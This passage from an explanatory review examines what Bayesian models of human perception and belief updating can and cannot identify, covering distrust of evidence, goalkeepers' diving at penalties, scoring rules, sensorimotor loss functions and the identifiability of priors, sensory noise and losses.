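Excess movement also doesn't show that the forecasters broke Bayes' rule. People who wrongly believed that news reports were highly reliable could follow the rule exactly and still move too much. The finding contradicts the combination of Bayes' rule and accurate expectations about the news.

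### Should people believe what the experimenter tells them?

People can have good reasons not to take evidence at face value, and a researcher who ignored those reasons would mistake caution for a failure of reasoning. But if researchers can attribute any false belief to people, then, as in Molavi's case, no behaviour can count against the Bayesian account. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, argue that researchers should have to give a plausible explanation of why people hold the false belief, and should work out what else that explanation predicts.

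Their own story is distrust. People hear how a signal is supposed to work, but think there is some chance that it really works in another way. They then apply Bayes' rule to a mixture:

believed likelihood = t × stated likelihood + (1 − t) × alternative likelihood

Here t is the person's degree of trust, between 0 and 1. The person may have any t and any alternative in mind, but must use the same ones for every signal.

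Their example is a text message asking for money. Suppose a relative would send one with probability 2/3 if they needed money and 1/3 if they didn't, while an acquaintance would send one with probability 0.0002 if in need and 0.0001 if not. Need makes the message twice as likely from either sender, whereas a scammer always asks. The table also uses a prior of 0.5 that the sender is in need and a 1% weight on the possibility of a scam.

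| Sender | Probability of need with complete trust | Probability of need with 1% suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Acquaintance | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Suspecting a scam hardly matters for the relative, whose requests are common. In the acquaintance's case it leaves the request with almost no value as evidence, because a request is about 67 times more likely to come from a scammer than from the acquaintance.

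This gives a way to test for distrust. If someone trusts a signal completely, only the ratio of its likelihoods matters, so making it rarer in every state without changing that ratio has no effect. Noor and Yang show that the same is true of several well-known non-Bayesian rules, including Grether's formula with its adjustable weights on the prior and the evidence. An experimenter can therefore keep the ratio fixed, make the signal rarer, and see whether people's answers change. If they do, none of those non-Bayesian rules is right, and distrust is one possible explanation. Another is a 2012 model by Ortoleva, in which people abandon their prior when they see something very unlikely. That isn't Bayesian updating, but it would also make people respond differently to rare signals.

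Noor and Yang also prove that, conversely, people who satisfy all the standard requirements of Bayesian updating except the one about rarity must be acting like a distrustful Bayesian with a single level of trust and a single alternative in mind. People who follow Grether's formula sometimes violate one of the other requirements. Someone who would prefer one bet to another whether a signal came from source 1 or source 2 should also prefer that bet when they don't know which source sent the signal.

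Requiring a single level of trust limits which choices by the contrarian with the lamp can be described as Bayesian. Suppose this person gives a weight of 0.6 to the stated reliability and 0.4 to the possibility that the lamp is always wrong. They will think an 80% lamp is right only 48% of the time, and will open the other box. But if the experimenter replaces it with a 99% lamp, they will think it is right 59% of the time, and should start following it. If they went against the better lamp too, their choices would need a different explanation.

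Distrust of this sort may be common. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of people behaved as though they weren't completely confident in how the signals worked. Such distrust can also produce conservatism. If Edwards's participants had given a weight of only 0.5 to the stated contents of the bags, and the other 0.5 to the assumption that red and blue chips were equally common in both, they would have given a probability of 0.6 after a single red chip instead of 0.7.

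### Which assumptions carry the testable content

Bayes' rule alone forbids people to believe again in a possibility they had ruled out, and not much else. The other predictions that an experiment can contradict come from assumptions about what people value and what they believe about the evidence: which signals could occur, how often they occur, and how they depend on the state of the world.

In perception, the most important of these assumptions is that people know how noisy their own impressions are. The people Herce Castañón and colleagues tested didn't allow for the noise in their own reasoning, so they may have fallen short of the ideal observer without breaking Bayes' rule.

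Experimenters can't observe such beliefs directly, but they can make some of them much harder to hold. Shmaya and Yariv suggest generating the information during the experiment. Someone who watches the experimenter draw chips from a bag has less room for strange conjectures than someone who reads a paragraph about 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Long practice also helps, because a person who expects a signal that never comes will eventually notice.

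The researcher can also ask people to forecast their own later beliefs, as in the work of Bohren and Hauser (described by Molavi and by Noor and Yang). Our doctor could say, before seeing any patients, how often an examination should leave the probability of flu below 0.5. If the answer is "never", no Bayesian account can fit the doctor. If it is "about half the time", the doctor may be a Bayesian who is wrong about symptoms.

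Edwards's chip problem shows how this can work with real data. People who said about 0.76 instead of 0.97 gave the answer of a Bayesian who thought the bags were 57% and 43% red, not 70% and 30%. That belief would be odd, since Edwards had told them the numbers, but their answer alone can't rule it out. Asking them after a single red chip can, because a Bayesian with this belief should say 0.57, whereas a person who understands the bags but combines the chips badly should say 0.7.

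The card experiments of Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler suggest that the errors come at least partly from combining evidence badly. People reacted less to several cards than to one card that was as informative as all of them together, and a fixed mistake about the strength of each card doesn't explain this. A defender of the Bayesian account could reply that people think the cards aren't independent, so that each one partly repeats the last. But that adds a further belief, which an experimenter can test by asking people to predict the next card.

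## What if we do not know what people are trying to achieve?

A researcher might know exactly what someone believes about the evidence and still be unable to work out their prior from their choices, because choices also depend on how much the person minds each possible error. Someone who keeps opening box A may think the prize is probably there, or may especially mind missing it when it is there.

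### Trading a prior for a loss

A Bayes-optimal person who has seen evidence E gives each action a score and picks the action with the lowest one. The score is the sum, over all the states of the world, of

prior × P(E | state) × loss from the action in that state

Dividing each action's score by P(E) would give its expected loss under the posterior, but it would not change which action is chosen, because every score is divided by the same number.

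Suppose we multiply all the losses in each state by any positive number, which can differ between states, and divide that state's prior by the same number. The two changes cancel, so every action keeps its score. The altered priors may not add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total corrects this and changes every score by the same factor. So the person will make the same choices as before, whatever the evidence.

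Suppose Anna gives box A a prior of 0.8 and assigns a loss of 1 to either error. Ben gives each box a prior of 0.5, but assigns a loss of 4 to missing the prize when it is in A and a loss of 1 to missing it when it is in B. The table shows their scores when the lamp points to B.

| How often the lamp is right | Anna, opening A | Anna, opening B | Ben, opening A | Ben, opening B | Both open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
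| 70% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.60 | A |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.20 | B |

Each of Ben's scores is 2.5 times Anna's, so they would make the same choices with any lamp, however many trials they did. Someone with a prior of only 0.2 for A would also make these choices if missing the prize at A were 16 times as bad as missing it elsewhere.

The same substitution works for continuous quantities. To explain why faint patterns look slow, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson assumed that people expect slow movement. An observer who expected all speeds equally, but minded errors more when the object was slow, would give the same answers. Few people would find that observer plausible, but we can't rule it out from the answers alone.

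### Betting on an operation

Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that if someone's preferences among bets are consistent in certain ways, a set of probabilities explains them all. But that set is unique only if a prize is worth the same to the person in every state.

In 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann sent Savage a counterexample. A man's wife needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He can bet $100 on her survival or on the toss of a coin, and he prefers to bet on her survival because the money would mean little to him without her. Savage would have to conclude that the man thinks she will probably live.

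Suppose a man believes his wife has a 0.5 probability of surviving, and money is worth a third as much to him if she dies. He will then bet as if her odds of survival were 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. Savage replied that people can imagine any outcome in any state, even a wife who dies and is restored to her husband. That may help people examine their own beliefs, but it doesn't help a researcher who sees only their bets.

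### Why goalkeepers dive

Anna and Ben differ in how much they mind being wrong in each state. A modeller who also assumes that people can like or dislike an action for its own sake can explain much more behaviour, including that of someone who always does the opposite of what the lamp indicates. The standard example of such a hidden goal comes from football.

Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers*, analysed 286 on-target penalty kicks from top leagues and championships. The ball takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to reach the goal, so goalkeepers must choose what to do at about the same time as the kicker.

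| Goalkeeper's action | Kicks | Saves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dived left | 141 | 20 | 14.2% |
| Dived right | 127 | 16 | 12.6% |
| Stayed in the centre | 18 | 6 | 33.3% |

Goalkeepers dived for 94% of penalties, though they were more likely to make a save if they stayed put. Bar-Eli and colleagues suggested that a goal feels worse to a goalkeeper who stood still, because everyone expects a dive. Given how often each choice worked, diving is the better choice if conceding a goal while standing still feels at least 30% worse than conceding one while diving.

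They then surveyed 32 top Israeli goalkeepers, and 25 considered diving more normal than staying. Asked how bad a goal would feel after each action, 17 gave all three actions the same rating, and 15 of those chose the top of the scale. Of the other 15, 11 said they would feel worse after staying and four said the opposite (p = 0.059). This is weak support, and Bar-Eli and colleagues didn't check whether the goalkeepers who would feel worse after staying dived more often.

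Bowers and Davis use a later paper by Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie (2009) to show how freely modellers can choose utility functions. The 2007 paper called the diving a bias, but the later one called it optimal for a goalkeeper whose utility includes feelings about the result. It used the same reasoning to explain why kickers usually shoot low, even though they score most often by aiming for the upper corners. Perhaps missing the goal altogether feels worse than having a shot saved. Bowers and Davis find this reasonable, but point out that goalkeepers who maximised saves would have counted as optimal too.

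The diving also has an explanation that doesn't involve feelings. Azar and Bar-Eli (2010), in *Do soccer players play the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium?*, asked 21 leading Israeli goalkeepers where penalties go. They put about 10% in the centre, but 28.7% of the 286 kicks went there. The next table combines each percentage with the recorded success rates for each pairing of kick and dive.

| Share of kicks to the centre | Saves if staying | Saves if diving left | Saves if diving right |
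|---|---|---|---|
| 28.7% (recorded) | 17% | 12% | 11% |
| 10.4% (goalkeepers' estimate) | 6% | 13% | 13% |

A goalkeeper who believed the lower figure would dive simply to save more goals. So either a mistaken prior or a hidden loss could explain the diving, and we can't tell from the dives alone which is right.

The table also suggests that the 33% success rate overstates the advantage of staying, because ten of the 18 goalkeepers who stayed faced a central kick, nearly twice the usual proportion. They may have been lucky, or may have stayed because they noticed something in the kicker's run-up. With the usual mix of kicks, staying would save 17%, and diving would be the better choice if conceding while standing still felt only about 6% worse than conceding after a dive.

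*Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) rejects the idea of a bias. It adds 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga and argues that Bar-Eli and colleagues were wrong to treat the kickers' choices as fixed, since kickers would respond if goalkeepers stayed more often. Azar and Bar-Eli calculated the equilibrium, the point at which neither player can gain by changing strategy. Goalkeepers would stay 11% of the time, not far from the actual 6%. However, the kickers aimed at the centre 29% of the time instead of the equilibrium 20%, so a goalkeeper facing them would still have done better by staying.

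The explanation based on feelings becomes testable when it predicts something besides the dives it was meant to explain. Goalkeepers who say they would feel no worse about conceding a goal after staying in the centre than after diving should stay more often. If a bonus made saves more valuable without making failure more embarrassing, all goalkeepers should stay more often. If goalkeepers dived less after researchers told them how many kicks really go to the centre, mistaken beliefs about this were probably why they had dived so much.

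### Setting the payoffs

In a laboratory, researchers can announce the payoffs instead of guessing them. Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy did this in 2003 with a pointing task. People earned points by touching a small green circle on a screen in less than a second. They lost points if they touched a red circle that overlapped it, in some conditions five times as many as the green circle earned.

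Nobody can point precisely at that speed, so the best place to aim is on the side of the green circle away from the red one. How far to shift the aim depends on the penalty and on how much the person's touches scatter. In a simplified version, touching a strip 18 mm wide earns 100 points, touching anywhere to its left loses 500, and touching anywhere to its right earns nothing.

| Scatter of the finger (SD) | Best aim, to the right of the strip's centre | Average points, aiming at the centre | Average points, best aim |
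|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 1.6 mm | 91 | 94 |
| 6 mm | 3.6 mm | 53 | 71 |

The researchers measured each person's scatter, so they could calculate the best aim without fitting anything to the choices they wanted to explain. People aimed further from the red circle when the penalty was higher, and earned nearly as much as they could have. The shift is better evidence than the earnings, because someone with a steady hand loses very little by ignoring the penalty. Anyone who only wanted to land near the middle of the green circle wouldn't have shifted at all, so the payoffs must have influenced people's aim. But in a later reaching study, people still aimed at the wrong spot after a day of practice.

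### Do people want what the experimenter pays for?

People may not adopt the payoff an experimenter sets as their own loss function. Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, tested this with a version of Körding and Wolpert's hidden shift. The shifts had a skewed distribution, so the most common shift differed from the average. Correcting for the most common shift hits the target most often, whereas correcting for the average shift gives the smallest squared error.

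In the first experiment, three groups of ten people were told to hit the target and made 2,000 reaches each. Two groups only saw where the cursor went. The third also received two Canadian cents and heard a pleasant sound whenever they hit the target on trials with a clear cursor. When they had no glimpse of the cursor, all three groups corrected for the average shift to within about 1 mm, and the payments made no detectable difference.

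In the second experiment, people who found out only whether they had hit the target corrected for the most common shift, so they could learn that shift. People who could also see the size of their errors corrected for the average shift and kept missing the target, though hits still earned money.

The last group behaved almost optimally for the goal of keeping squared errors small. A researcher who assumed that they were trying to earn as much as possible would wrongly conclude that they had learned the shifts badly. Maddox and Bohil proposed this sort of conflict between goals to explain why people adjust too little to payoffs in simple decisions.

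People adopt some imposed goals more readily than others. In the timing task of Acerbi and colleagues, most people adopted the lopsided error measure, but the display determined how large each error looked. Cashaback and colleagues' participants saw one error and were paid according to another.

### Measuring the cost of an error

Researchers can also use skewed errors to measure a loss function. In *The loss function of sensorimotor learning* (2004), Körding and Wolpert controlled the errors that people experienced while aiming at a target, and inferred the loss function from how people's aim changed as the errors became more skewed.

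Suppose 80% of shots land 1 cm to the left of where you aim, and 20% land 4 cm to the right. The average error is zero, so someone who minimises squared error will aim straight at the target. Someone who minimises absolute error will aim 1 cm to the right, so that most shots hit the target exactly. If the loss is the size of the error raised to some power, each power between 1 and 2 leads to a different aim.

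| Power | Best aim, to the right of the target |
|---|---|
| 2 (squared error) | 0 cm |
| 1.7 | 0.4 cm |
| 1.5 | 0.7 cm |
| 1 (absolute error) | 1 cm |

Körding and Wolpert found that the loss people assigned to an error grew roughly with its square when the error was small, but more slowly when it was large. The best-fitting power overall was about 1.7. People are therefore less sensitive to occasional large errors than models with squared loss assume.

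According to Cashaback and colleagues, other researchers have found a power of 2, and the loss function may depend on the task. The choice of power doesn't matter when the posterior is a bell curve, as in Ernst and Banks's experiment.

People's apparent tolerance of large errors might also reflect how they learn rather than what they value. Kim, Morehead and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant errors reveal limitations in motor correction*, studied the automatic corrections that people make when visual feedback doesn't match their movements. The corrections depended on error size only for errors below 6°, and people eventually corrected by a similar total amount across a wide range of error sizes. Kim and colleagues attributed this to a limit on how much people can correct.

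A learner who shifts their aim by the same small step after every miss, whatever its size, will settle where misses to the left and right are equally common. This is also the best aim under absolute loss. A researcher who measured this person's loss function would find that it penalises large errors less than squared loss does, though the person never considers how bad an error is. Kim and colleagues used a different task from Körding and Wolpert's, so this is only a possible explanation of the earlier result.

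### Inferring costs from ordinary behaviour

Outside specially designed experiments, researchers have to infer the prior and the loss function together. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, trained an artificial neural network to find the best action for many combinations of prior, noise and loss function. They could then quickly infer which combinations would make a person's actions optimal.

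A person who stops short of targets may expect them to be close or may find it worse to overshoot, and in simulations both explanations fitted the data. Varying the sensory noise helped to separate them. Running 45 trials at each of two noise levels gave accurate estimates of both the prior and the cost of effort, while 90 trials at a single level gave less certain estimates.

For example, two people might slide a puck 90% of the way to every target for different reasons. One wants to save effort. The other expects targets to be near the starting point, and gives that expectation a weight of 10%. If the targets are blurred enough to double the SD of the sensory noise, the person saving effort still slides the puck 90% of the way on average, but the other should rely more on the expectation and slide it only 69% of the way.

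This works only if the researcher restricts the loss functions that people may have. Someone who has no expectation about distance, but cares less about errors when the target is farther away, could match the second person at every level of blur. As with Anna and Ben, a difference in loss functions can produce the same behaviour as a difference in expectations, however the evidence changes. The mathematical results on what can be inferred from behaviour therefore depend on which loss functions the researcher allows.

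Straub and colleagues fitted seven cost functions to data from one example participant in each of three earlier experiments. For a person throwing bean bags at targets up to 3.4 metres away, a lopsided cost fitted slightly better than the others. For a person sliding a virtual puck, the data weren't enough to tell the cost functions apart. For a person producing a set amount of force, the best fit was absolute error plus a cost of effort. The estimate of this person's prior changed greatly with the choice of cost function, so a researcher who assumed squared loss could have been badly wrong about what the person expected.

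*People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2026), a conference poster, applies the method to a wider range of published data. The best-fitting cost function was always lopsided and usually included a cost of effort. Squared error never gave the best fit. In most tasks, people's priors matched the real distribution of targets well.

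Effort is a plausible cost, since moving takes energy. But this method can't show that people are suboptimal, because it looks for the costs that would make their behaviour optimal. If someone stops short because they misjudge their own strength, the model may attribute this to a dislike of effort. A good check would be to change the effort required, for example by making the puck heavier, and see whether the previously estimated cost predicts the new errors.

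### Paying for honest answers

Asking people for their probabilities seems to avoid the trade, since Anna would say 0.8 and Ben 0.5. To encourage careful and honest answers, economists often pay people according to a scoring rule. A common one, the quadratic rule, pays a dollar minus the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For someone who believes the probability is p and says q,

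expected payment = 1 − p × (1 − q)² − (1 − p) × q²

This is highest when q equals p, so honesty pays best for someone who wants to earn as much as possible on average.

Many people would give up some average earnings for a safer payment, and under this rule they do better by moving their answers toward 0.5. If the value of money to someone rises with its square root, they would answer 0.74 when they believe 0.8, which lowers their average payment by less than half a cent. They would answer about 0.93 when they believe 0.97. So if Edwards had paid people by this rule, this much caution would explain only a small part of the gap between 0.97 and the 0.7 to 0.8 that people gave.

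Some researchers instead pay people in chances of winning a fixed prize, and more accurate answers make winning more likely. Caution about money then no longer matters, because everyone should prefer a better chance of the same prize. But both schemes assume that the prize is worth the same whether or not the event happens. The man whose wife is having an operation would say 0.75 under either scheme, though he believes the probability is 0.5.

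People also have to understand that honest reports serve their interests. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the scheme, which pays in chances of a prize, by asking people to report probabilities that the experimenters had already told them. When people had full information about the incentives, more than 40% of their reports were false, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports tended toward the middle, so in an experiment on updating they would look like conservatism. People were most honest when the experimenters withheld the numerical details of the payments.

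## Can priors, sensory noise and losses be recovered from behaviour?

Asking people for their probabilities is difficult, so most perception researchers still infer from people's answers the prior, sensory noise and loss function that could have produced them. A part of a model is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, warned that researchers trusted Bayesian models to recover these parts, although different combinations of them can produce indistinguishable answers.

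Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, worked out when researchers can tell the prior, sensory noise and loss function apart. Earlier studies assumed particular formulas for the prior and the noise, but these proofs allow any smooth shape. The sensory noise is easy to recover, but the prior and the loss function usually aren't unless the experimenter varies the amount of noise. In a widely used model of how people judge time, even that doesn't help.

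### The observer in the model

Suppose people see a tilted line and turn a knob to reproduce its tilt. In the model, the brain first converts the tilt into a noisy reading on an internal scale:

reading = F(tilt) + noise

F can be any smooth, increasing function. The noise follows a bell curve with the same SD everywhere on the internal scale, so the slope of F determines how precisely the brain registers each tilt. For example, if the SD is 2 units and the reading changes by 1 unit per degree near vertical, the noise there amounts to an SD of 2°. If the reading changes by only half a unit per degree near the diagonal, the same noise amounts to an SD of 4°.

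Fisher information, written J, expresses this as one number for each tilt:

J = (slope of F / SD of the noise)²

J is the precision of a single reading at that point in the range, so the reading's variance is 1/J. In the example, the variance is 4 square degrees near vertical and 16 near the diagonal. The smallest difference people can reliably detect is proportional to the square root of 1/J.

The observer then combines the reading with a prior and reports the tilt with the lowest expected loss, where the loss is the size of the error raised to a power p. The loss is absolute when p = 1 and squared when p = 2. As p approaches 0, the loss becomes all-or-nothing, so the best answer is the peak of the posterior. High powers penalise large errors heavily; with p = 8, doubling an error multiplies the loss by 256.

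### Where the bias comes from

For squared loss and low noise, the average error at each tilt is

bias = (1/J) × slope of the log prior + slope of 1/J

The first term pulls answers toward what people expect. If a line is 10° from vertical, the variance is 4 square degrees, and the log of the prior falls by 0.025 per degree away from vertical, the first term is 4 × (−0.025) = −0.1°, so the line looks 0.1° closer to vertical than it is. The same term makes faint patterns look slow to someone who expects slow movement.

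The second term is the bias that Wei and Stocker explained, away from values that the brain registers precisely. If the variance rises by 0.2 square degrees for each degree away from vertical, this term makes the line look 0.2° further from vertical. The net bias is 0.1° away from vertical.

Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2021), in *Bias and variance of the Bayesian-mean decoder*, had derived the same formula by treating the internal reading as a large number of independent signals. They call the two terms the prior effect and the encoding effect. Under Wei and Stocker's form of efficient coding, the prior effect cancels half of the encoding effect, which gives Wei and Stocker's formula with its factor of ½.

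Changing the power p of the error in the loss function leaves the first term unchanged and multiplies the second by (p + 2)/4. The posterior has a longer tail on the side where sensory measurements are less precise, and an observer who penalises large errors more heavily shifts the estimate further toward that tail. All-or-nothing loss is an exception. The estimate is then the peak of the posterior, which is less sensitive to the tail, and the multiplier is ¼, the value the formula gives for p = −1.

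### Recovering the noise

Researchers can recover J from a single noise level without knowing the prior or the loss function. They need to compare people's answers to two nearly identical stimuli:

√J = 3.54 × rate at which the chance of a larger answer to the larger stimulus rises with the difference between them

For example, suppose two lines differ by 1° and people give the larger answer to the more tilted one 57% of the time, 7 percentage points above chance. Then √J is about 0.25, so the noise has an SD of about 4°.

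The method works because a higher reading always leads to a higher answer, although the prior and the loss function affect what each answer is. The order of two answers therefore shows the order of the two readings. This is true of anyone whose answers rise with their readings, whether or not they follow Bayes' rule.

The formula assumes that people reproduce their estimate perfectly, but Hahn and colleagues prove that their main result, for two noise levels, still holds if hand movements add symmetric noise of a constant size or if people sometimes guess.

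### Recovering the prior when the loss is known

A researcher who also knows the loss function can recover the prior from the bias. Subtracting the second term from the observed bias and multiplying by J gives the slope of the log prior. For the line 10° from vertical, this gives (0.1 − 0.2) × 0.25 = −0.025, the slope we started with.

Hahn and colleagues simulated an observer with squared loss who expected mostly vertical and horizontal lines, and 1,000 trials were enough to recover the basic shape of the prior. High noise blurs the prior's details, though J can still be recovered. Very low noise also makes the prior harder to recover, because halving the SD of the noise reduces the bias to a quarter, and detecting the bias then takes about four times as many trials.

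### How the loss can hide in the prior

If the researcher doesn't know the loss function and has data from only one low noise level, the prior is no longer identifiable. An observer with power p₁ gives the same answers as one with power p₂ whose prior is

second prior ∝ first prior × J^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

For all-or-nothing loss, the formula uses −1 in place of p. In the example, an observer with p = 4 has a second term of 0.3° instead of 0.2°. But if that observer's log prior falls by 0.05 per degree instead of 0.025, the first term is −0.2° and the net bias is still 0.1°.

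The errors can be large. Suppose J is 16 times as high at vertical as at the diagonal, and the participant has squared loss and considers all tilts equally likely. The table shows what a researcher would conclude for each assumed power.

| Power assumed | Inferred probability of vertical lines, relative to diagonal ones |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing loss | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 (correct) | 1 |
| 4 | 4 |
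| 8 | 64 |

All five models would fit equally well. When Hahn and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials by an observer with squared loss, they couldn't identify the correct power of the loss function from the fit. Models with the wrong power recovered J correctly but not the prior.

This is a narrower version of the trade between Anna's prior and Ben's losses, and it arises even though the loss follows the same rule for every tilt. If J is the same everywhere, the prior can be recovered, because multiplying it by a constant changes nothing, but it may not be possible to recover the loss function.

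### Varying the noise

Two observers whose biases match at one noise level can usually be told apart by measuring how their biases change with noise. Under the bias formula they would match at every noise level, because both of its terms are proportional to the variance of the noise. But the formula is an approximation, and the terms it omits grow faster than the variance and usually differ between the two observers.

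Hahn and colleagues prove that two noise levels are enough to identify the prior, J and the power in almost all cases, provided both levels are low. The researcher only needs to know that the levels differ, not what they are. Experimenters can change the noise by adjusting the contrast, the exposure time or the delay before people answer.

In simulations with 2,000 to 40,000 trials, one noise level was not always enough to recover the power, even with 40,000 trials. Using four noise levels instead of one could help more than doubling the number of trials. Two levels worked best when one was high and the other low.

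*The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision* (Wei and Hahn, 2024), a conference poster on an early version of this work, also considered noise in the stimulus itself, such as a pattern of patches with scattered tilts. Stimulus noise can separate the prior from the loss function too, but it was less effective than noise inside the observer in the 2026 simulations. It weakens the parts of the bias that reveal the loss and makes people's answers more variable.

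Tasks in which people only choose between two options are less informative. Researchers need three noise levels, and probably more trials, to identify the same parts from comparisons of two noisy stimuli. In the urn tasks that Mu and colleagues reanalysed, the value people place on being right and the randomness of their choices affect behaviour only through their ratio, so researchers can't estimate either one separately from the choices.

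### Judging the tilt of a line

Hahn and colleagues tested their theory on data from *An oblique illusion modulated by visibility* (de Gardelle, Kouider and Sackur, 2010), in which people reproduced the tilt of striped patches. The patches appeared for 20, 40, 80, 160 or 1,000 ms, giving five noise levels across 9,936 trials.

Hahn and colleagues first estimated J separately for each of the five exposure times, using 1,000 trials for each. J was always higher for vertical and horizontal patches than for diagonal ones, and the five curves had nearly the same shape. That shape also matched discrimination thresholds that another researcher had measured directly, which is independent support for the estimates.

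The loss function was harder to recover. With 2,000 trials from one exposure time, the best- and worst-fitting powers usually differed by less than 5 in log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the data are under each model. When the same number of trials came from two exposure times that differed greatly in precision, the gap could exceed 20. The full data favoured high powers, such as 8, and a nearly flat prior, which matches the experiment, where all tilts were equally common.

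With a flat prior and low noise, a power of 8 makes the push away from vertical 2.5 times as strong as it would be under squared loss. Anything else that strengthens the push but is missing from the model could also produce a high fitted power, so a power of 8 may not mean that people try especially hard to avoid large errors. Körding and Wolpert estimated a power of about 1.7, but for a different task, aiming at a target. No one has independently measured the loss function for judging tilt.

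De Gardelle and colleagues found that the push was greatest when the patches were moderately visible, and smaller when they were very clear or very hard to see. The low-noise formula can't explain this, because it predicts that the bias keeps growing with the variance. Hahn and colleagues fitted the full model without that approximation, and it accounted for the biases. Their reanalysis didn't test the original explanation, which was that people sort tilts into categories only when they are sufficiently aware of them.

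### The exception that matters for timing

"Almost all" here means that if the prior and F were drawn at random and independently, the probability of a combination that varying the noise can't resolve would be zero. But brains may not combine them this way. Efficient coding, for example, ties precision to the prior, so the guarantee doesn't settle whether such observers are identifiable.

At least one exceptional combination is a common model of how people judge time and other magnitudes. Its first part is Weber's law, which states that discrimination thresholds grow in proportion to the magnitude, so F is a logarithm. The second part is a log-normal prior, which is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. The best answer then has an exact formula:

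log of answer = w × reading + (1 − w) × [log of prior median + (p − 1)/2 × prior variance]

Here w is the weight on the reading, which falls as the noise rises, and the prior variance is on the logarithmic scale. For all-or-nothing loss, −1 again replaces p. The loss function appears only inside the square brackets, which also contain the prior's median but not the sensory noise. A researcher who assumes the wrong power can therefore compensate exactly by changing the median, and the two models will match at every noise level.

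Suppose someone has squared loss and a prior for time intervals with a median of 800 ms and an SD of 0.2 on a log scale. The observers in the table all give the same answers, however much noise there is.

| Power | Prior median |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing loss | 849 ms |
| 1 | 816 ms |
| 2 | 800 ms |
| 4 | 769 ms |

The loss function cannot be recovered at all, but the prior varies by only about 10% from the top of the table to the bottom. The shift in the median is proportional to the prior variance, so the ambiguity would be greater if people expected a wider range of intervals.

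The problem extends to the slow-speed prior if thresholds for speed also obey Weber's law. Someone who reports the most probable speed and has a prior proportional to 1/speed^0.5 gives the same answers, at every level of contrast, as someone who reports the mean and has a prior proportional to 1/speed². Both priors favour slow speeds, so researchers can recover the prior's direction but not its steepness.

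This seems to conflict with the simulations by Straub and colleagues, which used the log-normal model and separated the prior from the cost of effort by using two noise levels. Hahn and colleagues point out that those simulations considered only squared loss with an added cost of action, so the power of the loss was fixed and did not have to be estimated.

Straub and colleagues also found that, with data from a single noise level, they could recover only the ratio of the prior's SD to the sensory noise's SD. This ratio sets the weight on the sensory reading. The scatter of people's responses doesn't separate the two SDs, because in this model movement noise grows with the size of the response, just as sensory noise does. Straub and colleagues fixed the sensory noise at its true value, which corresponds to measuring it separately in a real experiment, as Ernst and Banks did.

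### Time intervals, and a way out

Hahn and colleagues then reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Remington and colleagues, in which people reproduced time intervals at one noise level. In the best-fitting model, precision followed Weber's law and the prior had a single peak and was close to log-normal. All the powers fitted almost equally well. Even in a simulated version with four noise levels, the power was impossible to recover.

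This weakens one conclusion from the 2010 timing experiment at the University of Washington. Squared loss fitted people's answers best, but the researchers had assumed that people expected every interval in the range equally and none outside it. If people had instead learned a smooth prior close to log-normal, that fit would be much weaker evidence about their loss function.

Hahn and colleagues propose changing the prior by getting people used to a different distribution of intervals. In their simulations, a prior with two peaks made it possible to recover the power from four noise levels, but not from one. They have not yet tried this with people, and in the timing experiment by Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar, most people failed to learn two peaks accurately. A poorly learned distribution might still be enough, since almost any departure from the log-normal shape should work in principle.

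People can learn a prior with two peaks in some tasks. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation of Probabilities*, asked 26 people to judge what percentage of dots were a given colour, and made the percentages cluster around two values equally far from 50%. Their judgements moved toward those values, and the prior recovered from the judgements peaked there too. A rival model, in which precision matches the prior, predicted that judgements would move away from the peaks.

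Tong and colleagues assumed squared loss. A different exponent in the loss would have multiplied the recovered prior by some power of J. In their earlier analyses J was highest near 0% and 100%, so this could change the relative heights of different parts of the prior, but it probably couldn't create two peaks in the right places.

### What the method assumes

The proofs apply when the noise is low, but they don't specify how low it must be. Hahn and colleagues advise researchers to check by simulating their own experiment. The theory covers quantities that vary along one dimension, such as tilt, duration or speed, but not, for example, the meanings of words. It also assumes that changing the noise doesn't change the shape of F, although simulations suggest that the results can hold despite some violations of this assumption.

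The restriction on the loss function is more serious. Hahn and colleagues consider only symmetric losses and leave asymmetric ones to future work, but Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf found that an asymmetric loss always fitted their movement data best. If the loss can also depend on the stimulus in any way, Anna and Ben's trade becomes possible again, and varying the noise can't prevent it.

The theory also assumes that the observer is Bayesian. With a known loss function and a single low noise level, the bias formula gives a prior for almost any smooth pattern of average errors, so a researcher could infer a detailed prior for an observer who has none.

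A Bayesian model can fail to fit if the experiment varies the sensory noise. Suppose someone reports every line as 1° too far clockwise, however clearly they see it, and at each noise level their precision is the same for all nearby tilts. If the noise variance is 4 square degrees, the log prior must rise by 0.25 per degree to explain the error. If the variance is 1, it must rise by 1 per degree, so no single prior fits both conditions. Hahn and colleagues recommend simulating answers from the fitted model and checking that they have the same biases and variability as the participant's.

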